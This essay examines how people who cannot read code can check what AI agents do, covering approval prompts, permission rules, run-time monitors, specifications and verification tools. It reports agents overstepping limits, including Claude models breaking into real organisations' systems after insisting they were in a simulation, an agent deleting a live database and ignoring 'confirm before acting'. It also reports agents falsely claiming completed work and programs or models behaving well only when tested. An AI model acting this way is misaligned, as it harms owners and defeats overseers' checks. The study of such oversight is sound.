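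Training can make agents ask for clarification more often. In one test, an agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across clear and vague instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time.

Agents can also state an assumption and carry on, which *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) identifies as one of the ways research agents respond. This is reasonable for a research report, because the reader can reject the report. But stating the assumption doesn't help if the agent assumed nobody needed the December copy and has already deleted it.

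### What the owner can see

Checks can come before, during or after the action. The table shows what each might tell an owner who cannot read commands.

| Check | What the owner might see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The command `find backups -mtime +30 -delete` | Almost everything, since she cannot read it |
| Preview | "14 files, including `december-accounts`" | Changes between the preview and the action |
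| Dry run | The same list, made by the deletion program without deleting anything | Effects the program does not simulate, such as later copies that stop working |
| Plan | "I will delete nightly copies older than 30 days" | Steps the agent adds later |
| Standing rule | "Always ask before deleting something" | Deletions that the software does not recognise |
| Run-time monitor | "Blocked: the new backup has not passed its test" | Anything nobody wrote a rule about |
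| Log | A list of the agent's actions | Effects that nobody recorded |
| Comparison of states | The files that were there before and are gone now | Whether she wanted them gone |
| Undo | The files, restored | Sent emails and permanent deletions |

A preview is most useful if the owner approves the list of files and the agent deletes exactly those. If she approves the command instead and the agent runs it a day later, another file may have passed the 30-day limit.

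Many tools show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give them enough information to decide. Approving even a short command such as `python3 setup.py` allows everything in a script that the user may never have opened.

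Some systems let people do more than accept or refuse a proposed action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can hand control back to the user, who can then change the details of an action or add context. With such a service, the owner could remove `december-accounts` from the list and approve the rest.

### Approving out of habit

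Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that people are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through each tester's coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check by a model that reviews each command blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone.

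Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the difference is very large. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval prompts do not keep people safe, but notes that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The check also cannot detect an unwritten arrangement with the accountant.

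People seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts. A plan may be easier to compare with what the user wanted because it is in ordinary language and covers the whole task. Some users may reject a plan only because they thought of something better.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that software should not treat repeated approval as a sign that the user would always say yes, and suggests that approval prompts show whether an action is recoverable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user still catches them, much as mutation testing plants bugs in code to see whether the tests catch them.

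### Rules set in advance

An owner tired of prompts could set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second relied on an automated review, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

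The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

The categories may help explain why so many people chose "ask". Spending, sending and deleting each included some actions the user had requested and some they had not. "Never delete" would have blocked deletions the user wanted, while "always allow" would have let through ones they had not requested. The owner has the same problem with her backups, because she wants the agent to delete some of them.

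Rules also need translating. Yan built a program in which a model reads the description of each tool an agent can use and decides which kinds of action the tool performs. On 100 tools the model had not seen, it agreed with people about the main action 90% of the time and about the full set of actions 69% of the time. If the model mislabels a tool that deletes things, the software might never apply the "delete" rule to it. The experiment avoided this problem by using labels a researcher had checked.

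An instruction in the request is weaker still, because nothing enforces it. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

### Rules about the order of events

The owner may not mind the agent deleting old backups as long as the new one works. That is a rule about order, which temporal logic can express. A temporal formula describes a trace, meaning a sequence of steps, using operators such as these:

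- `X p`: p is true at the next step.
- `F p`: p is true now or at some later step.
- `G p`: p is true at every step from now on.
- `p U q`: q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step until then.

The owner's rule might become `!delete U tested`, where `!` means "not" and `U` means "until". Under this rule, the agent deletes nothing until a backup has passed its test.

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a trace while it is still growing. It can block a deletion that comes before the test. It can report a missing test only if the rule sets a deadline, because a test required "at some point" might still happen later.

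The formula also has a fault that the owner can see from an example, without reading the formula. On Monday, a new backup passes its test. On Tuesday, the next backup turns out to be corrupt, and on Wednesday the agent deletes Monday's copy. The formula allows this because the restriction ended on Monday.

Two tools help people check such formulas piece by piece. Amster and colleagues describe both as ways of showing the user a round trip. In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), a language model shows which phrase of the request led to which part of the formula. The user can add, delete or edit these pairs, and the model then translates the request again.

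One of their examples is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The person who wrote it meant that b must hold immediately or one step later:

`G(a -> (b | X b))`

Here `->` means "implies" and `|` means "or". The tool produced `G(a -> X X b)`, which requires b exactly two steps after a. If a is a failed backup and b is an alert to the owner, this formula rejects an alert sent one step after the failure unless another is sent at the second step. Correcting the translation of "b must hold in the next two steps" fixed the whole formula.

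Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. The tool translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after at most three rounds of edits. The editors knew the intended formulas, so this shows that the corrections work but doesn't show that users would notice what needed correcting. The model dates from 2022, and a current one would probably need fewer corrections, but the user still has to read fragments such as `b | X b`.

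Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, present ARTEMIS, which asks about traces instead:

1. A model splits the requirement into phrases and writes several candidate translations of each in a restricted form of English that has an exact meaning in temporal logic.
2. The user checks that the phrases cover the whole requirement.
3. For one phrase at a time, ARTEMIS shows a short trace and asks if it is allowed. Like TiCoder, it looks for the question that splits the candidates most evenly.
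4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and repeats step 3 until no trace can tell the remaining ones apart.

In one requirement, an aircraft's autopilot must "latch" a pull-up when a sensor exceeds its limits. The model wrote nine candidate translations of this phrase, including ones in which the aircraft pulls up immediately, at the next step or eventually. Three traces were enough to choose one, while an older tool that compares candidates in pairs might have needed eight. Because ARTEMIS handles one phrase at a time, these traces show only whether the aircraft is pulling up, not the sensor or the pilot.

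Across five sets of real requirements, including some for robots, ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 traces for a requirement, while the older tool needed up to 93. On average, the older tool needed only 1.74 times as many. A program answered each question in place of real users, using a formula that experts had approved, so the study does not measure how often people misjudge a trace. For about 14% of the requirements, the model failed to produce an acceptable formula in 1,000 attempts, and the researchers had to add one.

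Even a correct formula works only if the monitor recognises the relevant events. An agent could reduce how long the storage service keeps backups, and the service would then delete them overnight. A monitor that watches only for the agent's own delete commands would miss these deletions.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Sometimes the error is in the agent's understanding of its environment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The instructions also did not say which systems belonged to the exercise.

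In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took the target's name to refer to the wrong company. The exercise's target was fictional, and a real company had a similar name. The model recognised that the company it had found was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the names matched and the model could reach the company's systems. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

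In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 misjudged the evidence about its surroundings, repeatedly stating that they were simulated despite clear signs that they were real. Separate copies shown the same signs without the earlier steps were much more likely to interpret them correctly. Making the signs clearer did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

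Anthropic also changed its own account. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three incidents, which the company then thought were closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs.

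A monitor can make the same mistake. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Such a monitor resembles a back-translator who has already seen the request. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour.

These were security exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Milder mistakes about what a request refers to also happen in everyday work. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent was reportedly working on a company's test system when it deleted the company's live database and backups.

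### After the action

An agent's own report is a poor record of what it did, because agents sometimes claim to have done work they have not done. A log kept by separate software is better, but a list of commands means little to the owner. A comparison of the server before and after, like the one Ji and colleagues used for scoring, could show her that 14 files are gone and nothing else has changed. They used a prepared list to decide which changes were right, but the owner has to judge that herself, and she may not remember what `december-accounts` was for.

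Making the deletion reversible would give the owner time to notice a mistake. The agent could move the files to a holding folder and delete them after 30 days, though this frees no space until then if the folder is on the same server. Deleted backups are harder to recover than other files, because people usually recover deleted files from a backup. The owner may not notice that the agent deleted the wrong backup until something else fails and she needs it.

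## When intent cannot be checked without reading the target language

The owner would at least discover a missing backup when she needed it. Other mistakes can stay hidden however carefully she checks, because they haven't affected anything she has seen so far.

Suppose she now wants reminders every month, and the agent writes a program to send them. Banks occasionally reverse a payment, and the accounting software records this in a separate field. One version of the program checks whether `paid - reversed < amount` for each overdue bill, and another checks only whether `paid < amount`. Both fit the description "emails everyone who still owes money on an overdue bill", and both have always produced the same list because no bank has ever reversed a payment to this firm. After the first reversal, only the version that subtracts reversed payments will send the affected customer a reminder.

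### Two programs that look the same

The general argument has three premises:

1. The owner cannot read the code, so she sees only outputs, explanations and back-translations.
2. Two programs can agree on everything she sees.
3. They can still differ elsewhere in a way she cares about.

It follows that she cannot tell which of the two she has. More exactly, let O(P) be everything she sees of a program P, and let V be the rule by which she approves or rejects programs. If O(A) = O(B), then

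V(O(A)) = V(O(B)).

If two programs give a user who cannot read the code the same evidence, any rule she applies to that evidence will approve both or reject both. If only one program does what she wants, one of those verdicts is wrong, and studying the same evidence more closely does not help.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) makes a similar argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* about testing whether an AI model has the right values. A model that recognises tests can behave well in them and differently elsewhere, so a finite number of tests shows only that it is one of the models that behave well when tested. This result depends on assumptions about what the model can do and what the tester can observe, just as the argument about the owner depends on its premises.

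She is better off than Quine's linguist in one respect. Quine thought there was no fact about which of two translation manuals was right, but the code determines which program the owner has, so someone who can read the code could tell her.

### Where the argument breaks down

The third premise fails if the owner has seen everything that matters. When she first asked the agent to email customers who had not paid, she wanted it done once, with that day's records. If she reads the whole list of names and the agent emails exactly those people, it doesn't matter what the query would have done with other records.

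A monthly program has to handle future records too, but sometimes there are few enough possibilities to check them all. Suppose the result depends only on the payment field (nothing, part, all or blank), whether the bill is due, and whether the account is open. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of customer, and the owner could judge one example of each. Adding whether a payment was reversed would double that to 32, and 20 yes-or-no fields would produce over a million combinations. Even with 16, she needs to know that the program treats all part payments alike and uses no other field, which a person or tool has to find out from the code.

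She may not need certainty, either. If she checks 300 randomly chosen customers and finds no mistakes, the 3/n bound puts the error rate below about 1%, which is probably good enough for reminders. But she can't use past records to check how the program handles reversed payments, because there have been none. The bound also doesn't apply if the program detects the test copy of the records and behaves differently there.

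A proof can give a user new evidence without requiring her to read code. Suppose a verifier tries to prove that every customer who still owes money on an overdue bill, after accounting for reversals, gets an email. If the proof succeeds for one version of the program and fails for another, she can tell the two apart. However, she now depends on the formal definition of "owes money", which she cannot read.

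She could also ask a programmer or a second model to read the code. This helps only if that reader would report a difference between the two versions, and someone who has never heard of reversed payments might approve both. She also has to trust the reader instead of the agent, which can still be an improvement if, for example, the reader is an accountant who knows how payments go wrong and is liable for bad advice.

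### Which checks reveal which mistakes

The owner's chances depend on the kind of mistake. The examples in the table are all things that the monthly reminder program might do.

| Deviation from her intent | Example | What can reveal it | How it can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong visible output | Dev is on today's list, although his bill is not due | Reading the list | The list is too long to read |
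| Rare case | The program ignores reversed payments | A test with a reversed payment, a second translation that handles it differently, or a proof | Nobody thinks of the case, and all the translations ignore it |
| Hidden side effect | The program also copies addresses to a mailing company | A record of everything the program sends, or an automatic check of the code | The record covers only the reminders |
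| Omission | The program never retries an email that fails to send | A test with a faulty address, or a question about failed emails | Nobody expects the missing step |
| Wrong concept | The program counts anyone who has paid something as having paid | An example such as Ben, or a detailed blind back-translation | The description repeats the owner's word "paid" |
| Deliberate concealment | The program behaves well only in the test copy | A proof that covers every input, monitoring in real use, or a reader the agent cannot influence | All the checks happen where the program can recognise them |

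The first five can happen by accident, and a new kind of check has a fair chance of exposing them. Concealment is harder to expose because whoever wrote the program may have designed it to pass the expected checks, so more tests in the same test copy would add almost nothing.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No algorithm can read every possible program for the owner and always tell her correctly whether its behaviour has a particular property, such as never emailing the same customer twice. Henry Gordon Rice proved this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

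Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains why with a gatekeeper that must stop any program that would ever open a safe. A program that runs some computation and then opens the safe is harmless exactly when the computation never finishes. A gatekeeper that judged every such program correctly could therefore tell whether any computation will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

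The difficult programs can be short and easy to read. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looks for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The safe stays shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Running the program for a while does not show whether the safe will ever open, since there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

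Bad behaviour is sometimes easier to establish than good behaviour. If a program must never open a safe, seeing it do so once proves that it breaks the requirement, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will. If every customer must eventually get an answer, watching can neither prove nor disprove that the program meets the requirement, because a missing answer may only be late and there are always more customers to check.

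A time limit makes the question answerable. The gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe within its first T steps by running it in isolation for T steps. But no gatekeeper can be right about every program and always be much faster than this. Someone could write a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If the gatekeeper finishes well before the time limit, the program has time to do this, and the prediction is wrong. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a machine could answer every such question about them. In practice, a program with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ states, which is far too many to check.

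These results concern methods that must work for every program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses the same kind of adversary, an AI model that contains the code of its own verifier, to argue that no program can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. Ordinary programs rarely cause this difficulty. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, it came from programs built to defeat the checker and was not typical. Random programs are a poor sample of what agents write, but compilers support the same conclusion. Although Rice's theorem applies to them too, Leroy proved that CompCert translates correctly.

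A gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by refusing any program that comes without a proof. It will refuse some harmless programs, but that matters little if the agent can write another version that is easier to prove. Pérez-Acle calls such evidence a receipt, which may be hard to find but is easy to check. On this view, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse.

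Rice's theorem also does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `reversed`, and a machine can always answer those.

The owner's difficulty starts with getting an exact statement of the property and knowing that it is the right one. The theorem assumes that an exact statement already exists, and it applies equally to an expert who reads code fluently, so it is not the main reason the owner has trouble.

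### Succeeding without a shared language

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) worked out when people can get help from machines whose language they don't know. One of their examples is a computer that has to print a picture but does not know which format the printer accepts. It can try one format after another, as long as it has some way to check what comes out.

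Their model has a user who wants something, a server that may be able to help, and a world in which the results appear. A referee decides from the state of the world whether the user has achieved the goal. The user doesn't necessarily see the referee's verdict and has to rely on **sensing**, which is a yes-or-no signal that the user can work out from what they have observed. Useful sensing has two properties:

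- It is *safe* if the signal turns negative, perhaps after a delay, whenever the user is making no progress.
- It is *viable* if the signal stays positive when the user is communicating successfully with a suitable server.

A server is helpful if some way of communicating with it achieves the goal. The main theorem is, roughly, that a user with safe and viable sensing can achieve the goal with any helpful server, without knowing its language in advance. The user lists all possible ways of communicating, tries the first until the sensing signal turns negative, and then moves on to the next. Safety ensures that the user abandons ways that fail, and viability that the user keeps one that works.

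Working down the list can take a very long time, because the number of failures depends on how far down the right way is. Goldreich and colleagues prove that for some natural classes of servers, no general method can do much better. They recommend starting with the most likely candidates. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2011), Juba and Sudan later looked for faster methods for users and servers with compatible beliefs.

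An owner who keeps rewording her request until the list of customers looks right is using the same trial-and-error method. Whether it works depends on how she judges the list. Plausibility is not a safe test, because a list without Cleo looks just as plausible. Comparing totals would be better. Of the five customers, Ada, Cleo and Eve each have £100 overdue (assuming Cleo's blank field means that she paid nothing) and Ben has £40, for a total of £340. If the reminders cover only Ada and Ben, they total £140. If the owner knows from her accountant that £340 is overdue, she can see that £200 is missing without reading any SQL. But if the agent calculates both totals with the same faulty query, they will match and she won't see the error.

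In the theory, sensing is necessary for a goal that a user has to achieve in a single finite attempt, because a user who can reliably stop only after succeeding already has a safe signal in the decision to stop. With an ongoing goal, however, a user can succeed without ever being sure of it, because the definition of success allows a finite number of failures.

Monthly reminders are closer to an ongoing goal, since the owner can correct in July what went wrong in June. Deleting backups is more like a single attempt. Goldreich and colleagues point out that people who wait for certainty before acting never make progress, whereas trying something and changing course does only limited damage. That is good advice when the damage is a late reminder, but not when one failure could destroy the only copy of the orders from the old website.

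### Reading a specification is also reading a translation

A machine can compare a program with a formal specification, but the specification is itself a translation of what the user wants, in a language she may not know. If someone translates it into English for her, the English needs checking too. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) opened a critique of program proofs by quoting the logician J. Barkley Rosser on definitions meant to match a vague intuition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

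The problem does not require a difficult specification. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives the example of a program that has to break a number C into two factors. The specification is that the program must produce numbers A and B such that

A × B = C.

Suppose someone proves that the program meets this specification, then runs it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows. They add a rule that neither number may be 1, but the next version can return −1 and −14. Smith concludes that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are consistent, and that specifications are as likely to contain mistakes as programs are.

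Each new formal description raises the same question, so the chain has to end with something the person can judge directly. Someone who has never read a specification can still see that 1 and 14 are not the factors they wanted, and the owner can say whether Ben should get an email. Lahiri describes how more formal statements can build on such examples, with tests validating a postcondition and postconditions guiding the search for further conditions that can support a full proof. The examples give only partial support, because a postcondition that agrees with ten approved examples may be wrong about the eleventh.

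### Dijkstra's objection to natural language

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacks the idea that computers would be easier to use if people could instruct them in English or Dutch. He wanted people to learn the formal language instead.

Dijkstra disputed the assumption, made by supporters of natural-language programming, that people would have less work if machines did more. He argued that the total amount of work is not fixed, because people and machines also have to communicate, and a badly chosen interface can make more work for both. He preferred narrow interfaces, which keep that communication limited and exact. Formal notation helps because a few simple rules determine which steps are allowed, and so exclude many kinds of nonsense that are easy to write in ordinary language without noticing.

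He supported this with a brief history of mathematics. He argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that algebra in the Muslim world died out when it went back to words after a timid attempt at symbols. In his account, progress came with the symbols that Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole designed, which let schoolchildren do what once took a genius. He guessed that if computers had accepted only natural language from the start, people might have needed a few thousand years to develop a good enough formal system.

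Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. Such machines now exist, and people with no training get working programs from them. The models can also write formal specifications, which Lahiri sees as a reason to try now what was impractical before. Agents still write formal notation such as Python or SQL, and compilers still reject nonsense in it, but the person making the request no longer has to write it.

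His warning about use has held up better. "Remove duplicates" sounds clear but can be read in two ways. Formal notation does not solve this problem, since an exact condition such as `paid = 0` can still be the wrong one, just as A × B = C was. Formal notation is good at excluding meaningless statements, but much less good at excluding statements that mean something the author did not want.

Many people never had the choice Dijkstra had in mind. Without an agent, the owner would have asked a programmer in English or gone through the invoices by hand rather than written a careful formal program.

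Natural language also lets people keep contracts short, because their readers have common sense. Smith's essay gives the example of a refrigerator contract that specifies temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. The buyer also wants the refrigerator to be sturdy, to weigh less than a ton and not to hurl objects across the room when the door opens, but nobody could list every such condition. Nor does the buyer expect it to stay cold with a toaster running inside. Smith noted that the computer programs of 1985 lacked common sense. Today's agents have a good deal of it, so a short request can convey much more than it states. But the owner cannot read the assumptions an agent makes on her behalf, and many of them never appear in the specification either.

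### Correct according to which model?

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Those assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Radar signals had bounced off the rising moon, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

Smith uses this incident to argue that correctness is always relative to a model, a simplified picture of the world. Designers write both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof can show that the program is consistent with the specification, but not that the model fits the world. If the model left out the moon, proving the warning system correct would not have revealed the omission, and neither would a simulation, because it uses the same model.

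The firm's records are a model of this kind. If Ada paid in cash and nobody entered the payment, a provably correct query will still send her a reminder. The same applies to the unrecorded agreement that she could pay in July.

In *Limiting Program Verification*, a 1996 reply, Ladkin argues that Smith goes too far. Some systems do rest on an approximate model, such as one that controls a patient's drugs using a rough picture of how the body absorbs them. But a description can leave out details and still be accurate. Calling a red jacket red leaves out its size, but is still exactly true. Likewise, a bowl of five oranges contains exactly five, whereas a scale model of an aircraft only resembles the aircraft. For a program about mathematics itself, there may be no gap between model and world.

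Ladkin also borrows an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. If people could know the world only through their models, they could never compare a model with the world, or even say what it was a model of. Since they can do both, they have some direct access to the world and can sometimes describe it exactly in a specification. To account for broken machines, he adds a condition to the specification that either the hardware has failed or the program does what it should.

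This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can prove a system correct, but it helps with only part of the problem here. Ladkin agrees with Smith that the requirements are the weak point. Removing duplicates from a list is the kind of task he has in mind, because the numbers in the list do not represent anything outside it. Even if the program matches its specification, somebody still has to know which of the two readings the user meant.

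Smith observes that people usually accept a program because it has worked well for a long time where they need it, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. For the owner, this means continuing to check the money that comes in, even after a verifier has approved the program.

### Pointing at the screen

If a specification has to use terms the user already understands, the app's own screen is a good source of them. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for people who build web apps by describing them to an agent. The user clicks on buttons, boxes and figures in the app to complete a sentence of the form "When I take [action], these update: [component]". The tool turns this sentence into a formal constraint and checks it against the code.

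In one of their examples, an agent has added discount codes to an online shop. The customer enters a valid code, clicks "Apply" and sees the message "Discount applied!" The program works out the lower price but neither displays nor saves it. The user can select the "Apply" button, the box for the code and the total, which gives the constraint

`P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1`

Here `A` is the user's action, `w` means that the program writes a value, and `r` means that it reads one. The 1 means "always", and a 0 would mean "never". To check the constraint, Vir and colleagues use CodeQL, an existing tool that turns code into a database of its possible paths and of where each value comes from. FlowCheck asks that database three questions:

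1. Can clicking the button lead to a change in the total?
2. Does every path through the code that handles the click change the total?
3. Does the new total come from the discount code?

In the faulty shop, no path writes to the total, so the constraint fails. FlowCheck does not run the app, and it always gives the same result for the same code and constraints. It avoids Rice's theorem by checking paths in the text of the program instead of everything the program might do.

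This partly answers the indistinguishability argument. Two shop programs can look the same in every test the user has tried while only one updates the total for, say, bookings with more than four guests. The user can't find the difference by reading the code, but the constraint will pass for one program and fail for the other. She has to trust FlowCheck and CodeQL, but they are fixed programs that experts can examine once for all their users.

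To test FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues had Claude Code build four apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each app and had an agent introduce 30 violations in all. FlowCheck caught all 30 with no false alarms. They also asked three language models to find the violations, using three prompts of increasing detail. The best result was 26 out of 30, from Claude Opus 4.7 with the longest prompt.

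The comparison favours FlowCheck because the tool had the constraints that the bugs violated, while the models received at most a list of features and general advice about what to check. The models also had only one attempt per prompt. The result shows that FlowCheck translates and checks constraints accurately, but not that it would find bugs nobody had written a constraint for. With the most detailed prompt, the models often found a bug and then dismissed it. One model noticed that a button did nothing for some users but decided that the code was unreachable and therefore not a defect.

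Models can also write the constraints. When Vir and colleagues asked them to do this for the Amazon app, Claude's score rose from five of the seven bugs to six, DeepSeek's from three to five and Gemini's from three to four. Many of the constraints were invalid, mostly because of wrong names or syntax. Constraints that a model writes from the code may also repeat the code's faults, so the user would need to review them.

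FlowCheck's constraints could fully express only 11 of the 23 different failures that Vir and colleagues found in an earlier study of apps from three AI systems. FlowCheck also cannot fully check drag-and-drop actions or apps built with React or Vue, two popular frameworks that create the page while the app is running. Vir and colleagues have not yet tested it with users, so nobody knows how well people would choose constraints or understand the results.

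Choosing constraints may be harder than users expect. Under FlowCheck's rules, the constraint for the discount code would also reject a correct shop, because a correct shop leaves the total unchanged when the code is invalid. The user would have to add a condition that the code is valid. She may not think of this, since even programmers often failed to notice that an assertion was too strict.

FlowCheck also checks where a value comes from but not how the program calculates it. If the shop's program raised the price by 20% instead of lowering it, it would still satisfy the constraint. A similar check on the owner's reminders could require that the list depend on the amount of the bill, the amount paid and the due date. It would reject `paid = 0`, which ignores two of the three. It would accept a query for overdue bills with `paid > amount`, which would send reminders to customers who had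 paid too much. The owner could see that mistake as soon as she read their names.
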